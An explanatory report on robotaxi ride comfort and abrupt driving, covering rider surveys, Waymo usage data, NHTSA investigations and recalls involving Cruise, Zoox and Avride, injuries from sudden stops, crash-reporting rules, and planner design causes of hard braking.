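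Unease is common even where robotaxis are easy to find. The USC Schaeffer Institute for Public Policy & Government Service surveyed 1,280 Los Angeles County residents between February and May 2026. According to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), 5% had used a driverless service in the past year, and 28% had used a service such as Uber or Lyft. Only 9% considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey. The researchers could not tell whether people distrusted Waymo's technology or the way other drivers would react to it, and smoother braking would do little to ease worries about other drivers.

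The crash record doesn't seem to have reassured them either. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American motor insurers fund. The study covered four cities, including Los Angeles, and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only collisions that police would normally attend.

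For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (2026), Deng and He interviewed 18 robotaxi riders in China, aged 19 to 29, in October and November 2025. They also drew on 22 rides by the researchers in three cities. The riders had first tried a robotaxi mainly because of low prices, recommendations from acquaintances and curiosity. Ride quality could still influence those recommendations, because someone who has had a jerky ride may tell friends not to bother. Interviews with riders can't show how often that happens, because they leave out the friends who stayed away.

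Deng and He also cite a Chinese study by Wei and colleagues, in which value for money, expected usefulness and expected enjoyment influenced people's intention to use robotaxis. Ease of use and other people's influence affected actual use. A smooth ride might contribute to usefulness or enjoyment, but the study's categories are too broad to show how much.

### Does riding change people's minds?

People who have ridden in a self-driving car are far more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't. Batur and Pendyala found a large gap in their university survey, as Bishop did in Pew's:

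| Survey | Answer | Have ridden | Have not ridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | "Extremely" or "very" comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala | "Somewhat" or "very" comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |

People who already like the idea of robotaxis are more likely to book one, so riders' greater comfort doesn't show that the ride made them more comfortable. In the survey in the second row, about 7% of adults had ridden in a robotaxi. Comfortable riders made up 5% of the whole sample and comfortable non-riders about 20%. If riding had changed nobody's mind, one in five comfortable people would have chosen to ride, against about one in forty of the rest. The whole gap in comfort between riders and non-riders could therefore arise if comfortable people were about eight times as likely to try a robotaxi. That is plausible, because people aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times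 as likely to have ridden as people aged 65 and over.

Riders' own accounts suggest that both explanations are partly right. According to AutoInformed, 47% of riders in a 2023 study by J.D. Power, a market research company, gained trust during a ride, and only 2% lost it. The other 51% already had a high level of trust and kept it. The study covered 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco, some of whom had seen a robotaxi but never ridden in one, and it relied on riders to report how their trust had changed. The experiment in Guangzhou is better evidence that an uneventful ride reassures people because it measured first-time riders' trust before and after the trip, though it had only 16 participants.

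### What riders like and dislike

In StreetWise, a British trial of self-driving cars, participants rated smoothness lower than any other attribute, but 67% of them called the ride smooth. A low ranking may therefore mean only that the other attributes did even better, and an engineer who saw only the ranking could easily think that passengers had found the ride rough.

StreetWise participants also struggled to separate safety, security and trust. This is a problem for any survey that asks about each one to find which best predicts willingness to ride. If people answer all the questions from one general impression, comfort ratings will correlate with acceptance even when comfort has no separate effect.

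Smoothness can also come with faults that passengers mind more. The Chinese riders whom Deng and He interviewed valued consistent driving from one trip to the next, but one of their main complaints was that the driving was over-cautious. A planner that brakes gently for everything might score well on acceleration and still annoy passengers in a hurry. The riders also disliked fixed pick-up and drop-off points, and some worried about dirty cars or about what to do in an emergency.

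In a 2023 American study, J.D. Power found that people who thought robotaxis drove worse than humans mentioned abrupt and unnecessary stopping, as well as collisions and other incidents. People who thought robotaxis drove better associated them with obeying traffic laws. Some of these opinions may have come from bystanders rather than passengers, and the software has changed a good deal since then.

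### Do customers come back?

The most direct figures on repeat use come from *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* by Earnest Analytics, which sells analyses of card payments. The company found that over 33% of Waymo's customers were still using the service 13 quarters after their first payment, compared with 23% for Uber and 14% for Lyft.

These figures are biased in Waymo's favor, because anyone with a 13-quarter history in early 2025 must have started by about the end of 2021. Waymo was then a small service that attracted enthusiasts. According to Earnest, it still had only about 1% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco two years after launching there in August 2021. People who joined by the end of 2021 were probably more likely to stay than ordinary customers are today. But the figures suggest that the ride was not bad enough to send most of Waymo's keenest customers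 back to human drivers.

Waymo then grew quickly. Its share of San Francisco's ride-hailing spending was over 14% in the first two weeks of January 2025, according to Earnest Analytics. By June, it had 27% of the city's market, ahead of Lyft, according to data from a different provider, YipitData, cited in The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports regulatory data showing 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, the most in any month so far. Some of this growth must come from Waymo running more cars and opening the service to more people, so it doesn't measure how much passengers enjoy the ride.

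It is also unclear how many customers switched from human drivers. Earnest Analytics found that Uber users spent an average of $189 on Uber in the quarter before their first Waymo payment and $174 four quarters after it. The drop suggests some switching, but the analysis doesn't compare these customers with Uber users who never tried Waymo.

A later analysis does. For YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026), the company used emailed receipts to follow 268 Uber riders who first used Waymo in the second half of 2025, and 9,493 in the same markets who never did. It compared the first six months of 2025 with the first six months of 2026:

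| | Took up Waymo | Never used Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Change in Uber trips | −13.8% | −13.2% |
| All ride-hailing trips, 2025 | 22.8 per person | 12.9 per person |
| All ride-hailing trips, 2026 | 25.3 per person | 11.4 per person |

Uber lost trips at almost the same rate in both groups, so these data don't show people leaving Uber because they preferred Waymo. Waymo may have added trips, or replaced journeys by Lyft, private car or bus. But the 268 adopters were unusually heavy users of ride-hailing, so later customers may behave differently.

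### Price, waiting, privacy and crashes

Customers have often accepted a higher price and a longer wait for a Waymo. Obi, a company that compares ride-hailing prices, reported in June 2025 that a Waymo cost on average 31% more than an Uber and 41% more than a Lyft, and had the longest waiting times, yet 70% of respondents who had used Waymo preferred it to both. Their preference could have come from the smoothness of the ride, but also from having the car to themselves, novelty or a feeling of safety. The findings come from Obi's own press release, and people unwilling to pay the premium were presumably less likely to have tried Waymo.

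Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) describes Obi's analysis of nearly 95,000 rides in and around San Francisco between late November 2025 and 1 January 2026. Tesla was cheaper than Waymo but slower to arrive, with about 156 vehicles to Waymo's 1,000 or so, and it still had safety monitors on board. Customers choosing between the two were weighing price, waiting time and whether a safety monitor was on board. Even with a record of every booking, analysts could not tell how much customers valued a smoother ride unless they accounted for all of these.

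Privacy is a clear advantage of robotaxis. In 2024, J.D. Power asked riders whether they would choose a robotaxi or a human driver if both cost the same. For a private conversation, 77% preferred a robotaxi, but in an area they didn't know well, riders preferred a human driver. The car's movements could be identical on both trips, so ride comfort can't explain the difference. Riders in China told Deng and He that they felt freer to do personal things without a driver, although they knew the car might be monitoring them.

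For some passengers, safety from other people is part of the appeal. In the Los Angeles survey, 21% of women considered driverless rides safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for rides with a driver, according to MyNewsLA. But fear of the technology can outweigh this appeal. InsideEVs describes a survey in which 56% of women in areas with Waymo service, and 69% of women elsewhere, were more worried about the safety of self-driving technology than about harassment or assault by human drivers.

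Comfort may matter more when people have fewer serious worries. Deng and He cite work by Liu and colleagues in which daytime robotaxi users prioritized comfort inside the vehicle, while night-time users relied more on having some control over the ride and on the company's reputation. J.D. Power found in 2026 that 54% of consumers had high trust in self-driving vehicles for picking up food, but only 31% for transporting children, a situation in which parents are unlikely to be thinking about ride comfort.

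People can also think worse of a company while becoming more willing to use it. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of Waymo declined in 2026 while they became more likely to consider the brand.

### Accounts of sudden stops

Individual rides can still go badly wrong. In *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride*, Potter retells the British broadcaster's account of booking two robotaxis in Texas for a newspaper column in November 2026. The first stopped around the corner from the pick-up point and stayed there, while its voice assistant said it was moving. The second drove normally at first, but Clarkson says it then ran red lights and braked hard for obstacles that weren't there. When it reached his destination, it kept going to look for a safe place to pull over, passing several that he thought were fine.

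Clarkson was worried for about ten minutes and wrote that he would "give it a miss" if the Cybercab came to London. The bad ride put him off, but abrupt braking was only part of the reason. Running a red light is dangerous however smoothly the car does it, and a car that won't stop takes away the passenger's last bit of control. Clarkson also had no way of knowing what the car had detected when it braked.

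Hively (2026), in *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride*, likewise notes that some riders have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes. Such accounts can't establish how often these problems occur. Tesla's robotaxi business had about 1,300 vehicles registered in Texas in mid-November, according to estimates that Potter cites, and passengers who have uneventful rides are unlikely to write columns about them.

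### Sleeping passengers

Other passengers relax enough to fall asleep. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes Ditto Kasendar's late-night ride home in Los Angeles. He remembers soft music, and then firefighters opening the door and asking if he was OK.

People fall asleep in taxis and on trains, and a Level 4 vehicle doesn't need its passengers to watch the road, so sleeping in a robotaxi doesn't prove that they trust it too much. But a taxi driver can turn round and wake someone up, while a robotaxi company may struggle to tell from a distance whether a silent passenger is asleep or seriously ill. A better way of waking people would solve much of the problem without making them trust the car any less.

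Sleeping is far more dangerous in a car with Level 2 driver assistance than in a robotaxi, because the driver is supposed to catch the system's mistakes. Someone used to dozing in robotaxis could be tempted to relax too much in their own car, particularly if it drives just as smoothly.

### Can a smooth ride create too much trust?

Ride comfort can in principle decide whether people use robotaxis, because passengers can learn very little about the risk of a serious crash from smooth rides. Suppose a regular customer takes 500 rides of five miles each. The chance of a crash with serious injuries or worse during those rides is about 1 in 36,000 at the rate implied by Waymo's own crash figures, and about 1 in 1,900 at the rate Waymo estimates for human drivers. The second risk is nearly twenty times as high, but in both cases more than 99.9% of customers would complete all 500 rides without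 a serious crash.

Passengers would probably also trust the service more in both cases. Most of the public trusts Waymo's cars less than the crash record supports, so pleasant rides would bring passengers' trust closer to the right level. With a new service that has a short or poor record, the same rides could lead passengers to trust it more than they should. Clarkson's second Cybercab, for example, drove normally at first.

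There is little direct evidence of excessive trust. Batur and Pendyala found that about one in five Americans said they would step into the road more readily if the approaching car was driving itself, and that people who had ridden in a self-driving car were about three times as likely to say so. Riding may have taught them that these cars yield reliably, or people who trusted the technology may have been more likely to ride. Either way, a pedestrian who steps out too close to a car is relying on it to brake very hard or swerve.

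The survey also suggests that experience doesn't make people trust the cars unconditionally. Riders were just as likely as everyone else to want the option of taking over manually if something went wrong. The survey included no question about how smooth their rides had been, so it can't show whether smoothness affected their trust. Testing that would require giving passengers smooth and rough versions of equally safe driving, then having them decide how far to rely on the car when it makes a mistake.

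## When does abrupt driving injure people or cause crashes?

Abrupt driving can injure people inside a vehicle by throwing them about, even without a collision, and unexpected braking can cause someone behind to run into the vehicle. The US regulator, NHTSA, has concluded that hard braking by vehicles from the robotaxi companies Cruise and Zoox contributed to 14 crashes. Seven people were injured, all in crashes with vulnerable road users, NHTSA's term for people such as pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Injuries without a collision are much harder to count because federal crash reporting leaves them out.

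### Why unexpected braking endangers the driver behind

Suppose a car is following a robotaxi and both are travelling at 50 km/h. The robotaxi brakes to a halt. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The gap that driver needs to avoid a crash depends on how hard the robotaxi brakes:

| Robotaxi's deceleration | Gap needed | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 3.4 m | 0.2 s |
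| 4 m/s² | 12.8 m | 0.9 s |
| 6 m/s² | 20.8 m | 1.5 s |
| 8 m/s² | 24.9 m | 1.8 s |

At 50 km/h, a driver one second behind a robotaxi has a gap of 13.9 m. That is just enough to avoid a collision if the robotaxi brakes at 4 m/s², but if it brakes at 6 m/s², the driver would hit it at about 32 km/h.

Hard braking for no visible reason is more dangerous than equally hard braking at a junction. At a red light, the driver behind can see why the robotaxi is slowing and may react in half the time, which would cut the gap needed at 6 m/s² from 20.8 to 10.4 m. On a clear road, the robotaxi's brake lights are the only warning. Unexpected braking is more dangerous still for a motorcyclist, who has no seat belt or bodywork for protection.

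### Zoox and the two motorcyclists

Two crashes in April 2024 led to the Zoox investigation. According to Zoox's chronology for the regulator, one of its test vehicles in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it. A motorcyclist behind was accelerating, apparently to overtake, and hit the vehicle. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes of traffic came up quickly behind another test vehicle and crossed from its left to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcyclist hit the vehicle. Both vehicles had a safety driver on board.

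NHTSA opened its investigation on 10 May. Its opening file, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024), describes the injuries in both crashes as minor. NHTSA then asked Zoox for data on every time the software's braking had exceeded certain thresholds, including one for deceleration. In its closing file, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), NHTSA concluded from these data that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, all with vulnerable road users.

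Three of the four collisions caused injuries, and Zoox had reported those three under the federal crash-reporting order. The fourth was not reportable. NHTSA did not explain why, but it may be because an impact that causes no injury or damage doesn't count as a crash under the order.

In March 2025, Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles. Shepardson and Sophia of Reuters describe two situations from the company's filing. In the first, the traffic light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. Zoox accepted that its software might have "reacted over-cautiously" and braked too hard. In the second, a motorcyclist or cyclist was approaching fast from behind, and the software might have wrongly predicted a collision. Braking then can cause the predicted collision if the rider would otherwise have gone round the vehicle.

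Zoox had already updated its test vehicles in July 2024 and its driverless robotaxis that November, so the recall did not send any vehicles to a garage. The company told NHTSA that neither problem had happened again since 28 April 2024, and that neither had ever happened in a driverless robotaxi. Its preliminary view was that the problems were too mild and too unlikely to be a safety defect, but it agreed to the recall "in light of NHTSA's position".

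NHTSA closed the case on 31 March 2025, citing data from Zoox that showed the update had resolved the hard braking. These data matter more than the absence of further crashes, because four collisions are too few for a crash-free period afterwards to prove much by itself.

### Cruise's hard-braking events

An earlier investigation of Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, followed a similar course. When the investigation began in December 2022, NHTSA's *Autonomous Driving System* (2022) listed three crashes and two injuries in a fleet of about 242 vehicles. According to Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), the car had braked hard in all three crashes in response to someone approaching quickly from behind. A safety driver was at the wheel each time.

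By August 2024, NHTSA had linked Cruise vehicles to ten crashes, four of which involved a vulnerable road user and caused an injury. NHTSA's closing file, *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), also lists 7,632 hard-braking events, or about 760 for every crash. NHTSA counted every event beyond certain thresholds, whether or not the braking was appropriate, and some of those stops may have saved a pedestrian. Many of the events that didn't lead to a crash would have been harmless to anyone outside the car if the road behind it was empty.

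NHTSA also looked at Cruise vehicles that had stopped and become stuck. None of the incidents it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury.

Cruise argued that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do, but its recall filing doesn't include the figures behind this comparison. Even if Cruise was right, its cars could still have a fault that the company could fix. NHTSA asked for a recall in July 2024, and Cruise filed one the next month for all 1,194 vehicles in its US fleet. As with Zoox, the remedy was software that the company had already installed.

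### Avride's lane changes

The newest of the three cases concerns steering more than braking. Avride has carried passengers in Dallas through Uber since December 2025, with an operator in the driver's seat. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. In NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), investigators who watched the videos describe cars changing lanes into the path of other vehicles or directly into them, and suggest that the software may have shown "inappropriate assertiveness".

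Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles that August. The recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (NHTSA, 2026), describes cars that could veer or merge without leaving a safe margin, sometimes with abrupt steering. The operator might have too little warning to intervene. Safety drivers did not prevent the Zoox and early Cruise crashes. Supervision is a weak safeguard against abrupt movements because a person has to notice the movement before correcting it.

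Avride attributes the fix to three software updates, the last of which had reached every car by 27 April, before the investigation began. The recall letter, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), covers only software from before the first of these updates, in January. Avride's crash reports ran until April, so some of the crashes may have happened after a supposed fix. Avride also writes that NHTSA cited 21 incidents, but the investigation's opening file lists 16.

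The recall covers lane changes and other sideways movements. NHTSA is also examining crashes in which Avride's cars failed to slow for a stopped vehicle or hit a stationary object. In those crashes the car seems to have braked too little or too late, so gentler driving would not have helped.

| | Cruise | Zoox | Avride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation opened | December 2022 | May 2024 | May 2026 |
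| Main behaviour | Hard braking | Hard braking | Unsafe lane changes |
| Crashes | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Injuries | 4 | 3 | 1 (alleged) |
| Vehicles in recall | 1,194 | 258 | 223 |
| Recall filed | August 2024 | March 2025 | August 2026 |

We can't rank the companies by these counts, because the Avride count comes from the start of an investigation and the others from the end, and the fleets drove different distances.

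### Injuries without a collision

The clearest official case of a passenger being injured without a collision happened at low speed. On 20 February 2020, an automated shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, was travelling at 7.1 mph (11 km/h) when it stopped suddenly. One of its two passengers slipped from her seat to the floor and sought medical attention, according to *Connected Electric Autonomous Vehicles (CEAV)* by Smart Columbus, the city's transport programme.

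Smart Columbus (2020) explained after its review that a slight deviation in the shuttle's steering had triggered the stop. EasyMile, the shuttle's French operator, considered stopping the safest response and told Smart Cities Dive (2020) that subways and trams sometimes brake more abruptly. That may be true, but many tram passengers are holding a rail, and the driver has usually seen a reason to stop.

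NHTSA suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states (Insurance Journal, 2020). The conditions for resuming service included seat belts and more instructions for passengers. Smart Columbus expected further adjustments to reduce sudden stops but not prevent them all, so passengers still needed the belts.

Abrupt driving has also injured test drivers. The news site TechCrunch reviewed the Waymo and Zoox injury records that employers must file with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that the records contain at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including sprains and whiplash.

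Transdev, a company that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 of the injuries in 2025, most of them from hard braking. Mogg (2026) writes in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* that one driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after a Waymo braked for no known reason. Richman describes a driver who took 175 days off after a Waymo braked hard for children in its path. Both accounts draw on TechCrunch's review, so they could refer to the same person. If the car did brake for children, braking hard may have been correct even though it injured the driver.

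Zoox's test drivers described abrupt braking for debris that wasn't there, and shutdowns in which an internal fault suddenly stopped the car. Some told TechCrunch that the company's modified Toyotas were still braking too hard in July 2026, more than a year after NHTSA closed its case. Their accounts don't necessarily contradict NHTSA's closing file, because the recall dealt with braking around cyclists and motorcyclists.

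The records can't show how likely a robotaxi passenger is to get hurt. Test drivers spend whole shifts in cars with unfinished software, with their hands close to a moving steering wheel. In one case, the wheel bent a driver's hand until he heard a crack. Estrada (2026) reports in *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* that some of the Waymo injuries happened in service depots, and that injuries rose as the companies drove more test miles. The increase therefore doesn't mean that the cars were braking worse.

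Zoox responded that some hard braking is necessary and that the injuries were minimal compared with millions of test miles. Checking the injury comparison would require knowing how many miles the same drivers covered over the same two years. If test drivers get whiplash while watching the road, a passenger looking at a phone could be at greater risk from the same stop.

### Unbelted, standing and older passengers

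An unbelted, forward-facing passenger has only seat friction and their own hands and feet to hold them back during braking. If friction can slow the passenger at 4 m/s² and the car brakes at 8 m/s², the passenger slides forward and hits anything half a metre ahead at about 7 km/h. If the car brakes at 3 m/s², the passenger doesn't slide. Injuries to unbelted passengers should therefore rise steeply once the car brakes harder than friction can slow them.

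The vehicle's speed limits how fast a passenger can slide through the cabin. In Columbus, the woman could have reached at most 11 km/h relative to the cabin, which is about the speed a person reaches after falling half a metre and is enough to injure someone who lands badly.

Standing passengers can fall during much milder braking. Hirshfeld's unsupported participants lost their balance at an average of 1.6 m/s², which is less than in many ordinary car stops. Once passengers start to fall, their height matters more than the vehicle's speed. A head that drops 1.6 m reaches about 20 km/h, even in a shuttle that was travelling at 10 km/h. This risk mainly concerns shuttles and buses because robotaxi passengers sit down, but it could also affect someone still settling into a robotaxi when it pulls away.

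Older passengers are more likely to fall during abrupt driving and more likely to be injured if they do. They tend to have slower balance reactions and less strength to catch themselves, and weaker bones can fracture in a fall that would only bruise a younger person. Braking that is unpleasant for a healthy 30-year-old test driver could put an 80-year-old in hospital. The incidents in the Columbus case and the OSHA records are too few and too mixed to show how much age increases the risk.

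Sudden stops in conventional public transport can seriously injure passengers. Vinasco (2026) reports in *Passenger sues San Francisco after sudden cable car stop* that a passenger suffered spinal and neurological injuries when a San Francisco cable car stopped suddenly in December 2025. A human was operating the cable car, so this danger already exists without self-driving software, though software could make it more or less common.

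### What federal crash reporting counts

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Its current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death.

Under this definition, the company's vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything. If a robotaxi brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide, the robotaxi is involved if its braking contributed or someone alleges that it did. But some vehicle must hit something, so a passenger who breaks a wrist against the seat in front during a sudden stop has not been in a crash.

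For a robotaxi driving itself on a public road, the rules work out like this:

| Event | Does the company have to report it? |
|---|---|
| Passenger goes to hospital after a sudden stop without an impact | No |
| Robotaxi hits a cyclist or pedestrian, causing injury | Yes, within five days |
| Car hits the robotaxi from behind and someone goes to hospital for treatment | Yes, within five days |
| Car hits the robotaxi from behind, causing over $1,000 of damage but nothing more serious | Yes, in a monthly report |
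| Car hits the robotaxi from behind, causing $1,000 of damage or less and nothing more serious | No |

An airbag deployment or a tow-away also triggers a five-day report. NHTSA wanted the $1,000 rule to filter out minor cases in which another vehicle hits a stationary self-driving car, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). But the rule also exempts a minor rear-end crash that happens after a robotaxi brakes for no reason, even if a passenger ends up with a sore neck. A cluster of such crashes could be an early sign of the fault that NHTSA found at Zoox and Cruise.

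The reporting gap is larger for injuries that don't involve a collision. The Phoenix test driver's injury appears in workplace records because it happened at work. If a paying passenger had suffered the same injury in that stop, neither OSHA's rules nor the crash-reporting order would have required a report.

NHTSA can still learn about such injuries from complaints and news reports, and companies must tell it about any safety defect they identify. It acted on the Columbus fall before the reporting order existed. But in May 2026 it declined to require reports of near-misses, because of the extra work for companies, and it kept its definition of a crash. It plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which could give the public another chance to comment on what the rules should cover.

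### Who is to blame for a rear-end crash?

Traffic law generally expects drivers to leave enough room to stop, so the driver behind often gets the blame for a rear-end crash. NHTSA instead considers whether a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. In Las Vegas, the motorcyclist was accelerating towards the Zoox vehicle, which braked harder than it needed to. A court might blame the rider, but NHTSA still had good reason to want the software changed.

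In the earlier example at 50 km/h, an attentive driver one second behind could avoid hitting a robotaxi that braked at 4 m/s² but not one that braked at 6 m/s². If there was no hazard, the harder braking turned a near-miss into a crash. A driver half a second behind would have hit the robotaxi in both cases, mainly because they were following too closely.

Sometimes a robotaxi's driving has nothing to do with a passenger's injury. In September 2026, a Waymo was waiting at a red light in Atlanta when a car hit it from behind, and a Waymo passenger reported a moderate injury. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the company's report. A simple count of rear-end crashes would group this crash with the San Francisco motorcycle crash.

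*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, examines 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 involving a driverless Waymo in which someone was injured or an airbag deployed. Waymo probably drove over 100 million miles in that time, so there was at most one such crash per 1.3 million miles. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. The analysis relies on crash reports that Waymo wrote, but it supports the view that a robotaxi's crash total is a poor measure of how often the robotaxi caused the crash.

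These figures don't establish whether other drivers hit robotaxis from behind more often than they hit human-driven cars. NHTSA doesn't collect mileage under the reporting order and warns that its data are not meant for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Human drivers also leave many minor bumps unreported. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) estimated that only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles were serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). Comparing all 736 with police records of human crashes would make the automated vehicles' crash rate look more than four times too high.

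Waymo's good overall record doesn't show whether abrupt braking causes crashes either, because a fleet can have fewer crashes than human drivers and still be hit from behind more often. Suppose human drivers had 100 police-reportable crashes over some distance and were hit from behind in 15 of them. Over the same distance, a robotaxi fleet with 68% fewer crashes, the reduction IIHS found for Waymo, would have 32. If half of those were hits from behind, the fleet would have 16, slightly more than the human drivers. To find out whether abrupt braking was responsible, researchers would also need to know how hard each robotaxi was braking in the seconds before the impact and whether there was anything in front of it.

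## Why do self-driving cars brake abruptly, and what does smoothing cost?

Self-driving cars usually brake abruptly because their software detects something that isn't there, detects a real hazard late, or wrongly predicts what another road user will do. Planning software can also cause jolts by changing its plans too often. Detecting and predicting hazards sooner makes the ride smoother and safer. Delaying or limiting the braking also makes the ride smoother, but it uses up distance the car may need, as it did when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

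### False detections

An automated driving system uses cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to update its estimate of what is on the road many times a second. If a stray reflection resembles an obstacle for a few updates, the planner may start braking, then release the brakes when the apparent obstacle disappears. If the deceleration builds at 10 m/s³ for 0.3 seconds, it reaches 3 m/s². The car has lost only 1.6 km/h by then, but the passengers feel a sharp jolt for no visible reason.

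*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports simulations in which researchers added false obstacles. On motorways, the car began emergency braking in 41.8% of runs, although in 72.6% of those cases the obstacle lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Deceleration exceeded 6.5 m/s² in 29.4% of the false braking events, compared with 4.8% in normal runs. Because the researchers created the obstacles themselves, these figures don't measure how often false detections happen.

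Errors in estimating distance can also cause abrupt braking. When the simulated car underestimated the distance to obstacles, it made 46.2% more emergency stops, with more jerk, and its average speed in stop-and-go traffic fell by 8.1%.

A car can also detect a real object correctly but wrongly treat it as being in the way. On a bend, for example, a parked car may be straight ahead but not on the path the vehicle is about to take. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* that kerbs and parked vehicles can seem relevant if the area a car checks for obstacles is too wide.

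### Late detections

A planner that detects a hazard late has to lose the same speed in a shorter distance. The car from the first section, travelling at 50 km/h, can stop at a gentle 2 m/s² if it starts braking 48 m away. Each second of delay uses up 13.9 m:

| Delay | Distance left | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 1 s | 34 m | 2.8 m/s² |
| 2 s | 20 m | 4.7 m/s² |
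| 3 s | 7 m | about 15 m/s² |

One second of delay in braking makes little difference to the passengers, but by the third second a collision is unavoidable, because a car on a dry road can decelerate at only about 9 m/s².

A self-driving car may brake abruptly because a van hid the hazard or because the software misjudged the distance to it. In simulations with false lidar data, overestimating distances by 20% delayed braking on motorways by an average of half a second. The time to collision fell below one second in 18.7% of runs.

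Checking too small an area also causes delays. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues simulated a car driving towards a post on the outer edge of its path, at up to 30 km/h and on bends of different sharpness. When the software checked a parallelogram in front of the car, it detected the post every time, but the car still hit it in 36.1% of trials because on tight bends the post entered the parallelogram too late. The car avoided every collision when the software instead checked the exact area its body would sweep through. Checking this area should also prevent some unnecessary braking, because it includes less of the roadside.

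### Uncertain predictions

Even with perfect detection, a planner has to predict what other people will do, such as whether a cyclist near a crossing will wait or set off. If the planner brakes whenever the predicted risk passes a threshold, small changes in the prediction can make the car brake, release and brake again. The Zoox recall involved a more serious fault, where the software could wrongly predict a collision and brake hard in front of a motorcyclist.

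Better estimates of other drivers' intentions can make driving smoother and faster. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TGLD*, designed a planner for joining a motorway and tested it with 36 people driving the other car in a simulator. The planner used that car's recent movements to estimate how clearly its driver was going ahead or making room. The researchers call this estimate the driver's trust in the automated car, although it mainly measures how predictable the driver is. In simulated merges, the automated car's average speed was higher and its maximum jerk was lower when the planner used the estimate.

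### Plans that keep changing

A planner usually produces a new plan several times a second. Suppose a car is coming up behind a slow lorry and can either slow at 1 m/s² to follow it or accelerate at 1 m/s² to overtake. If the car switches from one plan to the other within 0.1 seconds, the jerk is 20 m/s³, although neither plan is uncomfortable by itself.

Self-driving cars can brake abruptly when a planner scores several possible paths and always takes the best, because a tiny change in the scores can reverse their order. Song, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Shake the Wheel*, reduce the problem by choosing the path closest to the previous plan, measured by the greatest distance from any point on either path to the other path. They then refine the chosen path with information from earlier moments. On recordings of turns, their planner's successive six-second plans agreed about a third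 more closely than those of an earlier planner, and 26% fewer of its plans led to a collision. In most of these tests, the software planned for recorded traffic without driving a car, so a "collision" means that the planned path overlapped with another road user.

Keeping to an old plan can be dangerous. In *Not All History Helps*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the earlier planner kept to an outdated plan. Its path was fine for three seconds, then drifted from the human driver's and overlapped with another vehicle at six seconds. They argue that old plans are useful in steady driving but mislead the planner when the car has to brake, stop or set off again. The team, which includes the earlier planner's lead researcher, built a replacement that learns when to give the previous plan less weight. Its collision rate at six seconds was 13% lower than the older planner's.

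Training a planner to avoid crashes doesn't necessarily make its successive plans consistent. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), extra training in simulated traffic raised a planner's score for avoiding collisions by 4.7 points and its score for keeping a safe time to collision by 4.1 points, but lowered its score for agreement between successive plans from 70.6 to 32.3. The training scored each plan separately, so it didn't reward consistency between them.

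Another solution is to keep the chosen path but adjust the speed gradually. The planner in *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) starts from the car's present acceleration *a*<sub>0</sub> and moves towards the new target *a*<sub>∞</sub>:

*a*(*t*) = *a*<sub>∞</sub> + (*a*<sub>0</sub> − *a*<sub>∞</sub>)e<sup>−*t*/0.6 s</sup>

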